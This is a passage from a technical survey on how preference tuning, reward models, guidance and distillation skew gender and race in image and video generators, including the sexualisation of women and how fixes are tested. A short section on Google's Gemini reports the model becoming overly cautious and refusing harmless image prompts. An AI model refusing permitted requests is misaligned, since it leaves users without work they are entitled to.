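Cai and colleagues also counted people in WebVid-10M, the video collection used to train the base generators. In 469,153 videos of the same activities, the average share of men was about 44.5%. The share was 74.1% in output from ModelScope, on which InstructVideo is based, and 87.9% in output from VideoCrafter-2, so both generators skewed male before any preference tuning, although the training videos did not. Tuning with HPSv2.0 moved the share of men further from that in the training videos, while tuning with HPSv2.1 or PickScore moved it closer. The comparison is limited because WebVid captions may mention gender and the video generators were built on image generators with their own training data. Cai and colleagues suspect that the male skew comes from those image generators.

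The celebrity-face generator is a better candidate for amplification. It takes no prompt, so there is no mismatch with captions. Its training images come from CelebA, where women are already the majority, and tuning with PickScore made the output more female. If the original generator matched its data reasonably well, the tuned one exaggerates the skew in that data. Mannering and colleagues describe the shift without giving the shares of women and men, so its size is unclear.

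Annotators' choices are a second source of skew, and tuning can reproduce their preferences without exaggerating anything in the generator's training data. In image pairs showing a man and a woman, annotators of the data behind HPSv2.0 favoured men for 18 of 26 activities. A split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time if neither gender had an advantage. In PickScore's data, people favoured women for 11 of 18 activities, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 48% of the time, so it is no evidence of a preference. Cai and colleagues also report a strong preference for White people, who account for 43% and 40% of the labelled people in the two datasets, but those figures could reflect how many of the images show White people.

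To tell whether a tuned generator exaggerates the annotators' preference, a researcher needs to know how often annotators chose the man in mixed pairs (one man, one woman) for the same prompt. If they chose him in 52.5% of pairs and tuning moved the generator from 50% to 88% men, tuning would have turned a slight preference into a large skew. The opposite happened with the purpose-built reward models, where the labels favoured women in every mixed pair but men still appeared in 65.4% of the videos.

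Some of a reward model's skew may also predate its training on human preferences. HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore all began as CLIP, which scored women 0.07 standard deviations higher than men in the same test. After preference training, HPSv2.0 scored men 0.60 standard deviations higher, so the annotators' choices, or the images they chose between, probably caused that lean. The average gender gaps for HPSv2.1 and PickScore did not differ significantly from CLIP's, so the large falls in the share of men after tuning with these two models cannot confidently be attributed to the annotators.

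## Sexualized depictions of women

Image generators can associate women with sexualised depiction, for example by showing a woman in underwear when the prompt asks only for a woman eating a pizza. The strongest evidence that a choice made after the main training increases this association comes from reward models, but it compares images from before and after optimisation and doesn't compare either set with the training data.

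### Measuring sexualisation

*Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models* (Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) defines sexually explicit content as sexual acts, sexualised body parts, sex toys, and suggestive nudity. Sexualised depiction is broader, because a picture can also sexualise a clothed person through pose or framing. Researchers detect sexualised depiction by using classifiers, measuring exposed skin, or asking people.

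Most studies use a classifier that labels images as "not safe for work" (NSFW), but the cut-offs vary. One classifier, NSFW-CNN, scores each image for five categories, including "porn" and "sexy". A common rule counts only images with a "porn" score above 0.7, so an image can score high for "sexy" and not be counted. Abdel Magid and colleagues used a classifier with four levels (neutral, low, medium and high) and counted every image rated above neutral. These two rules could give very different rates for the same images. Some classifiers also flag violence, so a flagged image may not be sexual. *UnsafeBench* (2024), a test of such classifiers, covers 11 categories of unsafe content.

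Abdel Magid and colleagues also measured exposed skin. A program divides the visible person into regions, and the score is

body skin / (body skin + face skin + clothes + hair).

The numerator excludes face skin so that portraits don't score high. If body skin fills 30% of the visible person, the score is 0.30. The score can register changes too small to trigger a classifier, but a swimmer and a person in a sexualised pose score the same if they show the same amount of skin. It also doesn't detect sexualised poses by fully dressed people.

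People can judge pose and context, but their ratings cost more and depend on the rater. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), raters tended to find images from neutral prompts less sexualised, particularly images of women. Sexualised images were more common with prompts that listed features a language model treated as undesirable, such as frizzy hair.

Some of this work uses "amplification" in a different sense. Hao and colleagues say that harm amplification occurs when an image's harmfulness exceeds its prompt's by more than a chosen threshold. Suppose 10% of the training images for an innocent caption are sexual, and so are 10% of the images generated from it. Those generated images can count as harm amplification even though the generator has only matched the rate in its training data.

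### When the classifier creates the difference

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three NSFW classifiers on more than 22,000 photographs of people, all of which they treated as safe. All three wrongly flagged women as unsafe more often than men. The gap was largest, at 17.9 percentage points, for a classifier that LAION released alongside LAION-5B. That classifier wrongly flagged 7.5% of all photographs in the same collection, which implies roughly 19% of the women and 1% of the men if both figures cover the same images. Most of the women were doing ordinary things such as eating or playing sport. The classifier made only one mistake on 11,685 photographs without people.

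*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) found this problem in art too, where two of three classifiers wrongly flagged female figures significantly more often than male ones.

Errors like these can make women and men appear to differ when they don't, but they affect a rate and a change in that rate differently. In the invented example below, the true share of sexualised images rises from 5% to 15% for both genders, and the classifier detects 90% of sexualised images. It also wrongly flags 15% of the non-sexualised images of women and 1% of those of men.

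| Invented example | Flagged before | Flagged after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 5.5% | 14.4% | +8.9 points |
| Women, false alarms stay at 15% | 18.8% | 26.3% | +7.5 points |
| Women, false alarms rise to 25% | 18.8% | 34.8% | +16.0 points |

Before anything changes, the classifier produces a false gap of about 13 points. If its error rates stay constant, however, it understates the rise for women, because constant labelling errors shrink a measured change. It exaggerates the rise only if false alarms become more common as the images change.

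Optimising images with a reward model could make a classifier flag them as sexual more often, even if the clothes and poses stayed the same. Leu and colleagues found that NSFW classifiers raise more false alarms for younger people and for lighter skin. When Mannering and colleagues optimised faces with the reward model HPSv2.1, nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger, and many moved into the 16–24 group.

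### Optimising for PickScore

Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts such as "full body photo of a female person", adding a race, an everyday activity, both or neither. These combinations of two genders, six racial groups and 35 activities give 504 possible prompts. The activities include eating a pizza, holding a book and riding a bike, but also sitting on a bed and running on the beach. The prompts specify gender but not clothing, so they leave open whether the person is sexualized.

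The researchers used the same three fast generators as in their race and gender test, and compared each image before and after noise optimisation with ReNO. PickScore caused the largest increases in flagged images and exposed skin.

| Effect of optimising for PickScore | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in flagged images | 19 points | 7 points |
| Rise in exposed skin, relative to men | 2.3 times | 1 |

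The figures in the first row, which the paper writes as 19% and 7%, are percentage points. The researchers scored each image 1 if the classifier flagged it and 0 if not, then averaged the difference between the two values. A rise of 19 points could take the rate from 10% to 29%, whereas a relative rise of 19% would take it only to 11.9%. The paper does not give the starting rates in its text, so the final rates are unclear. The largest increase for any pair of generator and reward model was 25 points, for PickScore with the distilled PixArt-α.

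A constant rate of classifier error probably doesn't explain the whole gender gap. If the true rise were equal for women and men, the classifier would have to miss more than half of the newly sexualised men to produce these figures, even if it made no mistakes about women and never wrongly flagged men. An increase in false alarms for women is a more serious possibility, but the skin measure, which doesn't use the NSFW classifier, shows a similar gap. The published examples also show people losing clothes and taking sexualised poses.

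The test gives weaker evidence that PickScore is worse than other reward models. The method gives each reward model's score a different weight, and the scores have different scales, so the optimisation may have been stronger with PickScore. That would not explain why images of women changed more than images of men under the same reward model. The problem is not confined to PickScore, since ImageReward and a scorer of aesthetic quality produced similar gender gaps in flagged images with one of the generators, SD-Turbo.

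### Sexual content in preference data

PickScore's training data, Pick-a-Pic, came from users who typed their own prompts. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (Wu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) notes that version 2 of the dataset contains NSFW prompts. Abdel Magid and colleagues report that an earlier study found child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic.

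This may explain the PickScore result. Someone who asks for a sexual image will probably choose the more explicit of two candidates, which is reasonable for that prompt. But if many of these prompts concern women, a reward model could learn to score images of women higher when they show more bare skin, even when the prompt mentions only a pizza. ImageReward's annotators rated images for harmlessness as well as quality, which may have made that model less likely to learn this.

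Nobody has confirmed this explanation. Neither paper reports the share of sexual prompts in Pick-a-Pic, or how often users preferred the more revealing picture of a woman or a man. Retraining PickScore without the sexual prompts and repeating the optimisation would test the explanation directly.

### Is there a training frequency?

To measure how much a generator amplifies the sexualisation of women, a researcher needs to know how often its training images sexualise them when the caption describes something ordinary, such as a woman eating pizza. The existing audits show that sexual content is present, but they don't report this rate. Leu and colleagues summarise audits that found explicit images and depictions of rape in LAION-400M, and thousands of suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B.

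*Automating Ambiguity* (2022) does relate sexual content to gender, but in ImageNet, a dataset made for image classification. The classes with the highest average NSFW scores mostly showed young women, and the bikini class averaged 0.859 out of 1. A classifier that flags women too readily would inflate this pattern, and a bikini class is a poor baseline for everyday activities.

Another approach is to infer what the training data contained from the images a model generates. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) examined nude images from several versions of Stable Diffusion. The models hid or cropped out the genitals in 54.15% of the male images but only 18.4% of the female ones, and they sometimes gave men female anatomy. The researchers conclude that the training data contained more female nudity than male. This is plausible, but the pattern was strongest in two versions made by the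 user community, so it may reflect their additional training data more than LAION. This approach also can't show how often female nudity appeared in the training data.

*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* found sexualised output even from models marketed by their developers as trained only on safe images. That claim is the closest we have to a known baseline for sexual images in the training data. If it were literally true, the sexualisation would be a new skew, absent from the data. But filters miss some images, so the true training frequency is probably low rather than zero.

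Filtering can also change the gender balance of the training data. If a filter wrongly removed 19% of ordinary photographs of women and 1% of those of men, a collection that began with equal numbers of each would end up about 45% women. A proper baseline must therefore come from the filtered images that the developers used.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* would make such a baseline easier to build for generators trained on that dataset. It provides more than 276 million boxes around people, with labels for perceived gender and race. A researcher could select images whose captions mention an ordinary activity, measure exposed skin separately for women and men, and do the same for the generator's output. Human reviewers could check a sample of both sets for errors that affect one gender more.

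### Guidance, distillation and changes to the weights

The experiments on guidance and distillation in the earlier sections did not measure sexualisation, but the two-group formula suggests how guidance might affect it. Suppose 2% of the people a generator draws without a prompt are sexualised, and 6% of those it draws for "woman" at *w* = 1. If nothing else about the images mattered, the target share would be about 17% at *w* = 2 and 38% at *w* = 3. If "woman" instead lowered the share relative to the unprompted images, guidance would lower it further. Samplers can miss these targets, so the prediction still needs to be tested.

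The effect of distillation is just as hard to judge from the PickScore experiment, because all three generators were already distilled before the optimisation began. Comparing each distilled model with its teacher on the same 504 prompts would separate the effect of distillation from that of the optimisation.

There also seems to be no published test that counts sexualised images before and after preference tuning changes a generator's weights. Mannering and colleagues came closest when they tuned a celebrity-face generator with PickScore, but close-up faces reveal little about clothing or pose.

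A direct test is already possible. Wu and colleagues used publicly released weights for a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned with Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic v2. A researcher could run the everyday prompts through this version and the original, using the same seeds and guidance scale, then compare the number of flagged images and the amount of exposed skin. Wu and colleagues warn that their own tuned model could generate NSFW content, but they don't report testing how often it does.

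### Thirty-six flagged images

In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate one image from the caption of each of 4,614 web photographs showing people. The generator's built-in safety checker flagged 36 of the generated images. Women appeared alone or with other women in 35.04% of the original photographs but accounted for 51.61% of the flagged cases.

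The published percentages correspond to only 31 flagged images, 16 from captions of photographs of women and 11 from captions of photographs of men. About 1.0% of the images from women's captions were flagged, compared with about 0.6% of those from men's. The 95% interval for women's share of the flagged images runs from about 33% to 70%, which includes the 35% expected if gender made no difference. The gender labels also come from the original photographs, so they may not match the people in the generated images.

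Garcia and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the generator sexualised women or the checker flagged them too readily. The second explanation is plausible, because when Leu and colleagues audited a version of the same checker, it wrongly flagged 131 of the 11,685 photographs without people (1.1%). Stable Diffusion's overall flag rate was 0.8%, so all 36 flags could be false alarms. Garcia and colleagues' test shows that flagged images were rare for these captions, but it cannot support a claim that the generator exaggerates sexualisation.

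### Community checkpoints

Many people use checkpoints, which are versions of Stable Diffusion that other users have trained further and shared. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) gave the prompts "woman" and "man" to the ten most downloaded checkpoints on CivitAI, a site for sharing them. They kept the seed, the guidance scale (6.5) and the number of steps (15) the same. The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. The gender difference was weaker in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, from which most of the checkpoints derive.

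Because the settings were the same, the checkpoints' weights probably explain why their images differ from those of the original models. But the comparison appears to use only one image per prompt from each checkpoint, and Wagner and Cetinic report no counts. If a checkpoint generated nude women half the time, there would be a 50% chance that a single image didn't show one. The images are reasonable evidence of a pattern among popular checkpoints, but there are too few to estimate how often any one checkpoint produces such images.

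They also don't show that a training method exaggerated its data. The people who make checkpoints train them on new images and mostly don't disclose them. If many of those images show nude women, a checkpoint that generates nude women may be reflecting its new data accurately.

This data appears to be highly sexual. Wagner and Cetinic examined the 40,000 most downloaded items on CivitAI, most of them adapters (small add-ons that modify a checkpoint). About half of the items with readable training captions had at least one tag from a "sex" category. Because a single tag is enough for an item to count, this figure is not the share of training images that are sexual. Many makers use automatic captioning tools that take their vocabulary from Danbooru, an anime image board with many sexual tags.

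Wagner and Cetinic also found that 85.44% of images shared on CivitAI that show women were rated above the mildest level, compared with 73.66% of those that show men. Users chose the prompts and decided which results to post, so these percentages don't measure what a generator does by default. The site's ratings also come partly from classifiers, which Wagner and Cetinic warn may flag images of women too readily.

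### Differences by race

An average for all women can hide large differences between groups. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) used a classifier to give each Stable Diffusion image a "sexy" score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.26 for "woman", 0.11 for "woman from the UK" and 0.63 for similar prompts about Latin American women. An average of 0.63 does not mean that 63% of the images were sexualised.

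Framing accounts for part of the difference. Images of American and European women were mostly headshots, while those of Latin American, Indian and Egyptian women often emphasised the breasts and hips. A headshot contains less for a classifier to flag, but the framing is itself part of the unequal portrayal. If this classifier shared the bias towards flagging lighter skin that Leu and colleagues found in others, it would tend to understate the gap.

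*When Image Generation Goes Wrong* reports that most of the people in its sexual images were White or Asian. This need not contradict the earlier findings, because it describes who appears in sexual images, not how often the generator sexualises each group. For example, a generator might draw 80 White women and sexualise 8 of them, then draw 10 Latin American women and sexualise 6. More of its sexualised images would show White women, but it would sexualise Latin American women six times as often.

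*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) makes the more useful comparison by reporting separate detection rates for each combination of gender, race and described attribute. It also warns that detectors may flag women more readily than men. None of these studies compares output before and after a change to guidance or tuning, so they cannot show that such a change widens the racial gap. Abdel Magid and colleagues wrote prompts naming six racial groups, which could be used to test this for reward models, but their graph separates the results only by gender, generator and reward model.

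## Testing whether images still match their prompts

A generator can meet a gender target and still produce images that don't match the prompt. Half of its pictures for "a photo of a mechanic" might show women, but if those women have no tools, overalls or car, the pictures no longer show mechanics. Anyone who reduces a skewed association therefore has to check prompt fidelity too. A fix should keep the requested content, follow any gender, race or clothing the prompt specifies, maintain image quality, and leave unrelated groups and details unchanged.

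*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 ways of steering the generator Qwen-Image away from stereotypes. The one that reduced stereotyping most also cut the share of images matching their prompts from 87.5% to 23%. The paper's main score gives zero to images that don't match the prompt and rates the rest higher the less stereotyped they are. The best configuration raised this score from 27.4 to 36.9, even though the share of images matching their prompts fell to 67.5%. Developers should therefore report that share separately.

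### Automatic scores

The simplest measure is the CLIP score, which is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the prompt, often multiplied by 100. It is quick to calculate, but you can't tell from a single score which part of the prompt is missing from the image. In *BAFIS* (2026), a study of occupational portraits, the generator with the highest CLIP score for English prompts ranked only fourth in people's preferences, although people may have judged more than how well the images matched the prompts.

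Question-answering scores rely on a vision-language model. For TIFA, a language model breaks the prompt into questions, and the score is the share that the vision-language model answers as expected. VQAScore is the probability that the vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows the whole prompt. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Soft-TIFA, which uses one question per object, attribute or relation and averages the probabilities of the right answers.

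Kamath and colleagues judge whole prompts by the geometric mean of the probabilities for each element, because one wrong element makes the image wrong. Suppose the prompt is "a male nurse holding a clipboard", but the picture shows a female nurse with a clipboard. If the probabilities are 0.95 for the nurse, 0.95 for the clipboard and 0.10 for the nurse being male, the ordinary average is 0.67, but the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 0.45. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, a correct image outscored an incorrect one 94.5% of the time with the geometric mean, 92.4% with VQAScore and 91.6% with TIFA.

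Earlier comparisons had mixed results on whether such scores improve on CLIP. *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation* (Li, 2024) found that VQAScore agreed with human ratings much better than CLIP did. But *Who Evaluates the Evaluations* (Saxon, 2024) found that TIFA and several similar metrics did not significantly outperform CLIP on a hard set of errors that generators make naturally.

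Automatic scorers can also become outdated. GenEval, a popular benchmark, uses an object detector trained on everyday photographs. Kamath and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human judgements and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 75.4% on GenEval but 93.1% when people judged it. In *EPIC* (2026), a newer model re-examined 227 images that GenEval had rejected and accepted 190 of them. The audit covered only rejected images, so it can't show how many bad images GenEval accepts. A fix that changes the style of the pictures may also change the scorer's error rate.

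Image quality needs a separate measure. *LightFair* (2025), which presents a debiasing method, reports FID and a score for visible artefacts. But if the real images in the FID comparison mostly show men, a debiasing method that generates more images of women can worsen FID even if no image looks worse.

### Human judgements and paired images

People can judge directly whether an image matches its prompt, but the wording of the question matters. Kamath and colleagues asked three people whether each GenEval image matched its prompt and, separately, whether its quality was good. Asking both questions helped people keep the two judgments separate, and all three gave the same answer for 85.1% of the images.

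Raters asked which image they prefer may favor attractive faces over a better match to the prompt. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate a leaderboard in which attractive generated faces competed with less attractive real ones. The generated faces led by about 124 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. A fix that made faces less glamorous could therefore lose such a contest even if its images showed the occupation equally well. Raters should be asked whether each image shows the occupation, without being told which images come from the generator with the fix.

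Researchers can also compare images made from the same prompt and seed before and after the fix. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) measures their similarity with CLIP and with DINOv2, another image-recognition network. High similarity suggests that the fix preserved the pose, background and composition. But changing a man into a woman also lowers the score, so a fix that does nothing would score best. The comparison is more informative when limited to images in which the person's gender stayed the same, or to the background alone.

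That method also uses CLIP to steer the images, so CLIP-based scores are not an independent check on it. Dai and colleagues had a similar problem because one model both rewrote the prompts and scored the results. When a different model rescored 297 of the scenes, the most promising configurations still reduced stereotyping, but none significantly improved the combined score, perhaps partly because the sample was smaller.

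### When the scorer shares the stereotype

A biased scorer can make a successful fix for stereotyping look like a failure. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested scorers including CLIP and VQAScore, and found that they tended to favour male faces for male-dominated occupations. A fix that produces more female mechanics can lower the score, even if the images depict the job just as well, because the scorer has the same bias that the fix is meant to reduce.

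*DebFilter* (Lee and Kim, 2026) used CLIP to score how well images matched their prompts. Images that the method had changed from men to women scored higher against a prompt such as "a female sheriff" than against the neutral prompt, while images that still showed men tended to score higher against the neutral one. Lee and Kim scored the changed images against gendered prompts and reported nearly equal averages, 28.65 before the fix and 28.76 after. But adding "female" to the prompt can raise the score by itself, because the word describes something visible in the changed image. The averages therefore don't show that the changed images depict the occupation as well as the originals.

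Scoring each gender separately avoids much of the problem. In an invented example, a fix raises the share of women among mechanics from 10% to 40%, and the scorer rates pictures of women 6 points lower than equally good pictures of men.

| Invented example | Share before | Share after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 90% | 60% | 80 | 80 |
| Women | 10% | 40% | 74 | 74 |
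| All images | 100% | 100% | 79.4 | 77.6 |

The overall score falls by 1.8 points, although neither group's score changes. In general, if *q* is a group's share, *m* is its average score, and a prime marks the values after the fix, the overall change is

Σ *q*′(*m*′ − *m*) + Σ (*q*′ − *q*)*m*,

where each sum runs over the groups. The first sum measures changes within groups, and the second measures the effect of the new mix. In the example, the first is zero and the second is −1.8.

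The second sum can also hide damage. If the scorer gave women 6 points more instead, and the fix lowered both groups' scores by 1 point, the overall score would rise by 0.8. *EvalGIM* (2024), a software library for evaluating image generators, already measures different groups separately.

This approach needs enough images of the rarer group from before the fix. It also corrects only for the change in gender mix. If the fix produces images of older women and the scorer gives younger women higher scores, the women's average score will still fall. Mannering and colleagues corrected for a similar problem by adjusting each score for the face's predicted attractiveness. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and the HPSv3 score from 0.33 to 0.09.

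They also showed that a score can rise even when an image contradicts its prompt. They used HPSv2.1 to optimise PixArt-α images for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". Predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348.

### Prompts that name the attribute

A fix for underspecified prompts should not override explicit ones. After a developer balances the genders shown for "a nurse", the prompt "a male nurse" must still produce a man. *BiasIG* measures this with an explicit score, which is the share of images that show the requested group. A fix that forced an even gender split regardless of the prompt would score about 50%.

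The two genders need separate results because a generator that always drew women would score 100% for "a female nurse" and 0% for "a male nurse", and the average would hide that failure. The explicit score also ignores the occupation, so a man in a business suit would count as a successful male nurse. Another question is needed to check that the picture shows a nurse.

The original generator may already fail some of these tests. When Dai and colleagues prompted Qwen-Image for "a woman mover helping with relocation", every image they sampled showed a man. For each scene, they compared a neutral prompt with one requesting the stereotypical attribute and one requesting its opposite. When all three images from the neutral prompt showed the stereotype, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time, but requests for its opposite succeeded 54% of the time. These rates don't describe ordinary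 prompts, because they selected scenes in which Qwen-Image tended to produce stereotypes. The failures still show why researchers should run the explicit prompts both before and after the fix.

Some attributes are unsuitable for this test because a picture rarely reveals them. For nationality and sexual orientation, at most 8% of comparisons succeeded on both explicit requests. The generator may have failed to show the attribute, or the judge may have failed to recognise it.

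### Side effects on other attributes

Changing one attribute can skew another. Luo and colleagues added racial terms to the prompt "tennis player" and counted the women that SDXL-Turbo drew.

| Added term | Women |
|---|---|
| None | 50.94% |
| White | 56.28% |
| Black | 40.00% |
| East Asian | 35.31% |
| South Asian | 21.88% |

Luo and colleagues single out the fall in the share of women among South Asian players and describe the other groups as balanced, but women are also only about a third of the East Asian players. If a service tried to diversify its output by adding one of these four terms at random, with equal probability, the share of women would fall to about 38%. Making the images more racially diverse would therefore create a gender skew, with women 12 points below an even split.

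*BiasConnect* (2025) systematically varies one attribute in the prompt, such as age, and measures how the distribution of another changes. *Mitigate One, Skew Another* (2025) notes that reducing one bias can reduce or worsen another. Researchers should also count combinations of attributes. A generator could draw equal numbers of women and men, and of Black and White people, but make every woman Black and every man White.

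### Google's withdrawal of Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app became known for over-correction. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, the app produced historically inaccurate images of people of various ethnicities, and Google paused the app's generation of images of people on 22 February.

The next day, Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people for requests such as football players or someone walking a dog. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time, the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that images should match requests for specific people, such as "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a ...",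 and requests with a particular historical or cultural context.

Raghavan's account is about a whole product, an image feature in the Gemini app built on the model Imagen 2. Raghavan doesn't say whether the tuning changed the model's weights, the users' prompts or something else, and doesn't mention a sampler setting. The case therefore provides no evidence about what happens when a developer changes the guidance scale.

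It does suggest two further tests. The first is whether images match prompts that determine who should appear without naming a gender or race. For example, "the signers of the US Declaration of Independence" should produce White men. The second is whether the model returns an image at all, since refusals have to count as failures. In the test by Dai and colleagues, a later Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, returned no image for 21.2% of neutral requests. Of the images it did return, 98.2% matched the prompt, but counting refusals as failures lowers the success rate to about 77%.

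### An acceptance test

Developers who choose the pass mark after seeing the results can usually find one that the fix meets, so they should write down the measures, margins, sample sizes and prompts before trying the fix. The test prompts should exclude any used to build it. Lee and Kim, for instance, built their correction from three occupations and left those out of later tests.

The fix should pass only if the whole 95% interval for the change stays within the margin. Finding no significant loss is not enough, because a small test will often miss a real loss. With a margin of 3 points, a fix with an estimated loss of 1 point passes if the interval runs from a loss of 2.5 to a gain of 0.5, but not if it runs from a loss of 5 to a gain of 3.

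The margins below are examples. The last column gives the number of images needed before the fix and again after it.

| Check | Margin | Images at each stage |
|---|---|---|
| Images of men show the occupation | Loss of 3 points | 2,600 |
| Images of women show the occupation | Loss of 3 points | 2,600 |
| Prompts for a man produce a man | Loss of 5 points | 500 |
| Prompts for a woman produce a woman | Loss of 5 points | 500 |
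| Share of people over 40 | Change of 5 points either way | 3,100 |

These sample sizes assume that images are independent, that success rates are 90% for occupations and 95% for explicit prompts, and that the share of people over 40 is near one half. With these sizes, a fix that changes none of these rates has a 95% chance of passing each check and, if the results are independent, about a 77% chance of passing all five. If it had only an 80% chance of passing each check, it would pass all five about a third of the time.

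Most of the computing time goes to generating enough images of the rarer gender. If women make up 10% of the original output, a developer needs about 26,000 images to obtain 2,600 of women. At 48 seconds per image, the speed Dai and colleagues report for Qwen-Image on one A100 processor, this takes about 350 hours. With a margin of 5 points, it would take about 125 hours. Quick checks during development can use fewer images. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), for example, uses one image per prompt while training a generator and four for the final evaluation.

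The plan should also state how much the fix must reduce the original skew, which scorer will rate the images, and how many people will check its labels for each gender. For prompts whose context determines who should appear, 300 images without an error would suggest a true error rate below about 1%. If the fix fails and the developer revises it, the next test needs new seeds and preferably new prompts, because repeated attempts on the same ones can eventually pass by luck.

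## Decoding-time interventions and how well they work

A decoding-time intervention changes how a generator samples or selects images without changing its weights. The simplest ones change a setting, while others need a search, a small trained network or several times as much computing. Some are meant to undo a shift caused by guidance or distillation, and others steer the output toward proportions an operator chooses, usually an even split.

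### Changing the settings

Lowering the guidance scale is the easiest intervention. In the FLUX.2 test by Kim and colleagues, the share of women varied by 15.9 points on average between *w* = 1 and *w* = 5, so lowering the scale to *w* = 1 could remove up to about 16 points of skew for a typical occupation. It would also halve the computation, because the sampler would not need the unconditional prediction.

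A small reduction in the guidance scale achieves much less. In the two-cluster model by Pfrommer and colleagues, going from 7.5 to 5 lowers the larger group's share by less than 5 percentage points, and most of the fall comes at lower scales. The lowest scales would help most but also harm image quality most, which is why Kim and colleagues left them out of their tests of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3. Lowering guidance can also move some occupations further from an even split, because guidance had brought them closer to it.

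A distilled student leaves even less room to lower guidance. Reducing DMD2's guidance weight from 1 to 0.5 brought its colours only slightly closer to the teacher's, and Yin and colleagues found that the CLIP score fell from 0.250 to 0.225. At a weight of 0.3, the score was 0.133 and the pictures mostly no longer matched the prompt.

Another option is to change what guidance pushes away from. Perturbed-attention guidance (PAG) compares the prompted prediction with a weakened version of itself instead of the unconditional prediction. Both versions use the prompt, so their difference should contain less of what the prompt implies about gender. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the distance from an even gender split at the worst guidance scale was 24.8 points with PAG and 32.5 with ordinary guidance. The CLIP score fell from 27.61 to 25.38, the largest drop of any method in the same paper.

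A sampler can also use a high guidance scale for only part of the run. The analysis by Jin and colleagues suggests that early guidance shifts group proportions most. If the sampler ran at *w* = 1 until the person's apparent gender was fixed and then raised the scale, the shares of men and women should stay close to those at *w* = 1.

Two findings suggest that delaying guidance for about a third of the steps would be a sensible first test. Gandikota and Bau found that SDXL's layout was largely settled after about 30% of its steps. In *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, changing the prompt's encoding during the first half of the run could alter the person, while changes between 50% and 90% of the way through mainly affected details. The delay would probably weaken composition, which early guidance strengthens. Limiting guidance to a middle interval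 also switches it off at the end, but this should hardly affect group shares because the person's gender is already fixed by then. These are predictions from theory and related experiments, so a developer would still have to count the people from each group in the output.

Noise in the prompt's encoding has a similar effect. CADS, as Tang and colleagues describe it, starts with a noisy encoding and gradually removes the noise. The early steps then depend less on the prompt, which should move the shares of women and men towards those in unprompted images. If 63% of the people in a generator's unprompted images were women, this would add women to its engineers and men to its nurses. CADS increases variety in general, but d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026) point out in *Debias Anything* that such methods do not aim for any particular share of a sensitive attribute.

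Using fewer sampling steps takes less computation but doesn't reliably reduce the skew. It reduced the skew slightly in one generator and increased it in another.

Weak Guidance changes the prompt's encoding more deliberately. Eunji Kim, who also worked on the FLUX.2 test, and others introduced it in *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation* (2025). It assigns each image a gender and shifts the encoding in that direction. The sampler uses the shifted encoding for the first 10% of the steps, then alternates between it and the original. The method needs no labelled images or extra predictions.

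Kim and colleagues rebuilt Weak Guidance for Stable Diffusion 1.5 because its code was not public, and checked that their version matched the published results on ten occupations. Over guidance scales from 2.5 to 12.5, the distance from an even split averaged 6.6 points and reached 12.0 at the worst scale. The CLIP score was 27.38, slightly below the 27.61 of ordinary guidance. Weak Guidance works worst at low scales because the shifted encoding acts through the prompted prediction, which has less influence when guidance is low.

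### Correcting the null prompt

StayFair, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, lets users choose any guidance scale and changes the null prompt instead. It first subtracts the encoding of "female" from the encoding of "male" and scales the result to a standard length. It then adds a multiple of this direction to the null prompt's encoding:

new null encoding = old null encoding + *α* × (direction from female to male).

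The right *α* depends on the prompt. If an occupation prompt produces 80% men at *w* = 1, the two-group formula implies that the null prompt must also produce 80% men for guidance to strengthen the match to the occupation without raising the share of men.

The table shows results for 33 occupations. Each distance from an even split is an average over these occupations, with each occupation measured at its worst guidance scale.

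| Generator | Distance, ordinary guidance | Distance, StayFair | CLIP score, ordinary guidance | CLIP score, StayFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32.5 points | 30.8 points | 27.61 | 27.62 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 43.0 points | 36.6 points | 27.36 | 27.38 |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B Base | 44.3 points | 36.0 points | 28.18 | 28.17 |

StayFair causes almost no measurable loss of prompt fidelity, but it leaves most of the skew in place. A distance of 36.0 points means that one gender still makes up 86% of the people in FLUX.2's images for an average occupation, compared with about 94% under ordinary guidance. Most of the remaining skew is model bias, which StayFair is not designed to remove. The gain on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is small partly because that test started at *w* = 2.5, above the scales where guidance shifts the shares most.

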